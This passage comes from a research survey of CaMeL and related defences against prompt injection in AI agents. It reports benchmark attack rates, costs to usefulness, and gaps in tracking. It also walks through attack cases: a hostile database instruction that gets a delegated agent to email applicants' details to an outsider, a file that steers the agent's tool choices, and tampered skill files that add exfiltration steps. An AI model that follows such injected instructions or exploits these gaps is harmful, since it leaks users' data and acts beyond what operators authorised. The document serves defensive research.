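Most tests of CaMeL use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel accounts, with attacks hidden in the material that the tools return. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) notes that the original evaluation recorded two successful attacks. In one, the operator had asked the agent to pay whatever a document said, which CaMeL's developers consider outside its scope. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews that mentioned a rival hotel, and the benchmark counted the mention as a successful attack. Schmidt Sciences, which supported the project, reports that CaMeL could still do most of its tasks. It also reports that CaMeL fended off all known attacks, which is a slight overstatement given the two recorded successes.

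In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) compared attack success rates with and without CaMeL on newer models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents under a central agent and ran 949 attacks for each model and set-up. They turned off CaMeL's security policies, so only the fixed program protected each agent.

| Model | Without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent |
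|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

Two older models account for nearly all of the average improvement. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, but Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that it is immune. In a large public competition where people adapted their attacks to the models, every leading model failed at least sometimes. CaMeL's limits should also hold against attacks with new wording, an advantage that a benchmark with a fixed set of attacks can't measure well.

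Garby and colleagues tested what the policies add by running CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two models. With the policies off, CaMeL completed 67% and 71% of the harmless tasks, and 5 of 622 attacks succeeded. With the policies on, none of 588 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 37.5% of the harmless tasks with either model. The test had just 16 different tasks, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop is large.

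The researchers also divided the 144 combinations of task and attack by how CaMeL could stop them. In 97, the attack needed a tool call that the program for the user's task would not contain, so writing the program first was normally enough to stop it. In the other 47, the attack could work by changing the data in a legitimate call, such as the recipient of a payment, which only the policies can reliably stop.

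*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing system, reports a similar trade-off on the full benchmark. With its adapted version of CaMeL, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. SecureClaw's developers have an interest in how a competitor performs, but their result is close enough to that of Garby and colleagues to be credible.

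### The cost of planning first

Many tasks are lost because CaMeL's planner has to anticipate which files it will need before any are opened, not because of security policies. An ordinary agent can open one file, find that it needs a second and open that too. Peters-Gill and colleagues identify this need to plan ahead as the main reason for failed tasks. Even with policies off, CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks on a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance work by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for the two strongest models.

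The planner can also misunderstand the job. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes a system that checks CaMeL's programs before they run. The system could check 22 of CaMeL's 28 AgentDojo policies this way. In the paper's tests, 22 of the 97 tasks failed with either system because the program didn't do what the user wanted.

Longer tasks are even harder for CaMeL. *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data* (2026) cites a benchmark, AgentDyn, on which CaMeL completed no tasks, and attributes this to tasks that develop after the first request. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer's screen. A program for an AgentDojo task had 52 lines and 5 tool calls on average, while one for a computer task had 213 lines and 41 calls because it had to allow for many things the screen might show.

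CaMeL also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the median AgentDojo task needed 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as without a defence, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025). The operator may save some money by using a smaller model as the reader. Willison adds that the reader could run on the operator's own machine, so the planner's provider would never receive the private documents.

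The operator must also write and maintain the policies, and answer a prompt whenever the policies don't settle a decision. CaMeL's developers acknowledge both burdens. The prompts should be easier to judge than a shell command, because the interpreter tracks whether an address came from an email or the operator.

### Gaps in the tracking

CaMeL's labels follow values as a program copies and combines them. But a program can also reveal a secret through which steps it runs. If it sends a message only when an account balance is high, sending the message reveals something about the balance, whatever the message contains. CaMeL covers the simple form of this leak, but Garby and colleagues found cases that its labels miss. They also criticise how CaMeL retries a failed program. CaMeL doesn't track the code that restarts the program, so a series of blocked attempts can gradually leak information.

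LLMbda is a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label. A computer-checked proof shows that the labels restrict what secrets can influence, but the proof doesn't cover whether a program finishes. Randori, an agent written in LLMbda, develops its program in a simulated environment and uses the operator's real data only once the program works. The planner can mark a piece of untrusted data as acceptable for a specific use, but only before reading any of that data.

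With its policies always on, Randori completed 65% to 75% of the banking tasks, depending on the model, and blocked all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks targeted the task of making whatever payment a document specified. These results suggest that much of CaMeL's loss of usefulness comes from its particular policies rather than from data tracking itself. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) reports comparable results using a typed programming language, without separating the planner from the reader.

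CaMeL also has a gap when one CaMeL agent delegates to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with a central agent, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applicants. The database contained a hostile instruction. Neither the central agent nor the database agent changed its plan, because their planners never read the data. But the central agent included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. That planner added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

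The repair, multi-CaMeL, splits each request between agents into a message and a set of values. The interpreter ensures that the message doesn't depend on anything a tool returned. The values go to the next agent's program with their labels, but that agent's planner can't read them. In the tests, this reduced the remaining 0.2% of successful attacks to none, with little further loss of usefulness. It is also a stricter version of the rule that a parent agent should treat its subagents' replies as data. In the earlier budget example, it would mark the invoices as coming from a stranger's email for as long as the tracking continued.

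### Skill text as instruction or data

A payment document that the operator tells an agent to follow is much like a SKILL.md file, because both are meant to direct the agent's work with someone else's text. Garby and colleagues found a case where a task told CaMeL to follow a file's instructions precisely. The planner, which couldn't read the file, wrote a program that could call any of several tools depending on the file's contents. With the policies off, the file's author could then choose the agent's actions, which CaMeL is designed to prevent.

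Researchers differ on how far an agent should trust a skill's text. *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* (2026) treats the text as input that an attacker may control, and looks for ways it can reach sensitive operations. Qu and colleagues argue that when a user tells an agent to follow outside content, such as a recipe, the actions that the content calls for are authorised "within the delegated scope". Neither work tests CaMeL with skills, so the consequences of each view have to be inferred from CaMeL's design.

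If skill text is trusted, the planner reads SKILL.md along with the request, and the skill can shape the program. This preserves what makes skills useful, but if a tampered document skill includes an instruction to make a backup to an outside server, the planner will add that step to the program. The policy might still block sending a private document there if the server's address were marked as coming from the skill. But the planner would copy the address into the program, where CaMeL couldn't distinguish it from an address the operator supplied. The policy would have to check such addresses against a list that the skill's author can't change.

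If skill text is untrusted, only the reader processes it, so the skill can supply information for a step but can't add one. A skill that describes a company's writing style would work well, since the program could pass it to the reader with a draft. At worst, it could spoil the draft. The PDF skill would be nearly useless, because its text explains which script to run and when, and the planner would need to have that information already.

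A compromise is to let the planner read a skill only after someone has reviewed that version, and to treat everything the skill fetches later as untrusted. The agent's software would need to label each piece of text with the skill it came from, but *Can Agents Trust Their Skills?* found that SKILL.md files reach the agent without validation or attribution. The labels also need to follow data from one skill to the next, because skills that are harmless separately can cause harm in combination. *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis* (2026) addresses this problem by modelling what each skill can receive, produce and affect.

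CaMeL doesn't control what a skill's scripts do while they run. It would treat a script as a tool, and Qu and colleagues point out that it assumes tools do what their descriptions say. The interpreter can check what the program passes to the script and label what comes back, but it can't observe the script opening another file in between. The operator still needs a sandbox to restrict which files the script can open.

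### Granting effects instead of tools

Wei and Xiong's November 2026 paper, introduced at the start, proposes a different way to limit a plan, which depends less on who influenced the plan. The operator grants the agent a set of effects for one task instead of a set of tools. An effect is a consequence, such as data disclosed to a particular person, a file changed or money spent. Permission to "disclose this summary to Alice" specifies what the agent may send and to whom, which permission to use a mail tool doesn't.

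Let $G$ be the effects that the operator grants for a task. Each possible tool call $c$ has an effect contract, $\kappa(c)$, which lists everything the call might do. A checkpoint outside the model allows the call only if

$$\kappa(c)\subseteq G$$

along with other conditions, for example that a required approval has arrived and that the data's labels permit its release. If a call has no contract, the checkpoint refuses it.

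In the meeting-notes example, the grant covers reading the notes and disclosing the summary to Alice. If hostile text persuades the agent to copy in Bob, the call's contract includes disclosing the summary to Bob, which isn't in $G$, so the email isn't sent. This holds even if the agent read the hostile text directly, so the proposal, unlike CaMeL, doesn't need to keep the planner from seeing it.

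This would suit skills well, though Wei and Xiong don't develop the idea. They sort the material an agent reads by its source. "Data" can inform the content of the work, "evidence" can settle a choice that the grant left open, such as which approved colleague is the manager, and only "authority" can change the grant. A skill's text could then shape the whole plan without being able to change the grant. A grant to send one reply to one supplier would have blocked the altered mail skill that got past SkillGuard. The altered Word skill that replaced politically sensitive words would probably still succeed, because the operator allowed the agent to change the document.

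### What the theorems assume

Wei and Xiong prove that delegation can only narrow authority. When an agent passes part of a task to another, it can remove effects from the grant or add conditions, but it can't add effects. After $n$ delegations,

$$G_n\subseteq G_{n-1}\subseteq\dots\subseteq G_0$$

so no agent in the chain can get permission for anything outside the original grant. They also prove that data can't widen authority. Text that an agent reads may change which call it attempts, but the checkpoint compares every call with the same $G$.

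A further result concerns what really happens, as opposed to what the checkpoint permits. If $E(c)$ is the set of effects a call actually has, and the contract lists them all, then

$$E(c)\subseteq\kappa(c)\subseteq G$$

| Result | Assumptions |
|---|---|
| Delegation can only narrow authority | Each delegated grant carries its exact limits in a form that checkpoints can verify, and every effect passes a checkpoint |
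| Data can't widen authority | Grants and contracts arrive with valid signatures, separately from ordinary data, and every effect passes a checkpoint |
| Actual effects stay within the grant | Every effect passes a checkpoint, and every contract is complete |

The proofs are short because the results follow almost directly from the definitions. If a checkpoint refuses everything outside $G$, nothing outside $G$ gets permission. Making the assumptions true is harder. They fail if even one online service lacks a checkpoint, or if a contract omits something the service does.

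The theorems also don't restrict choices that the operator left open. If the grant names both Alice and Bob as possible recipients, hostile text can still cause the agent to choose Bob. Narrowing each agent's grant doesn't limit what the agents spend in total. Two subagents that may each make one purchase can make two between them, so Wei and Xiong add a shared ledger that reserves money before any agent spends it. This works only if checking the budget and reserving the money happen as a single step.

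Contracts also have to be precise. If a mail service certifies only that a call may send mail to anyone, the checkpoint must refuse the message to Alice along with the one to Bob. Refusing is safe, but an operator will soon turn off a system that can't send their mail.

Someone also has to turn the operator's request into a grant. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) finds that existing methods usually leave this kind of translation to a language model, with no guarantee that the result is correct. A grant that is too broad will satisfy every theorem and still permit the harm. The proposal also requires fresh approval from a person for irreversible effects, such as payments and disclosures, so even routine mail could trigger approval prompts.

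Wei and Xiong have not measured their system in deployment, so there is no attack success rate, count of refused legitimate tasks or figure for overhead. They propose measuring unused authority and the number of prompts per task as well as successful attacks. They cite a test of one part of their proposal, narrowing, in cA2A, a system for delegation between agents. The test used 5,400 generated chains, and verifying a chain took about 0.22 milliseconds per step. None of the 55 existing systems they reviewed covers every part of the proposal.

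Calls to a skill's script are among the hardest to write contracts for, because the script's author can put anything in it. A sandbox could supply the contract. If the PDF skill's script can access only the tax form and has no network connection, then "may read or change this form" fully describes its direct effects outside the sandbox, as long as the sandbox works. That contract is coarse, but nobody has to read the script to know it is true.
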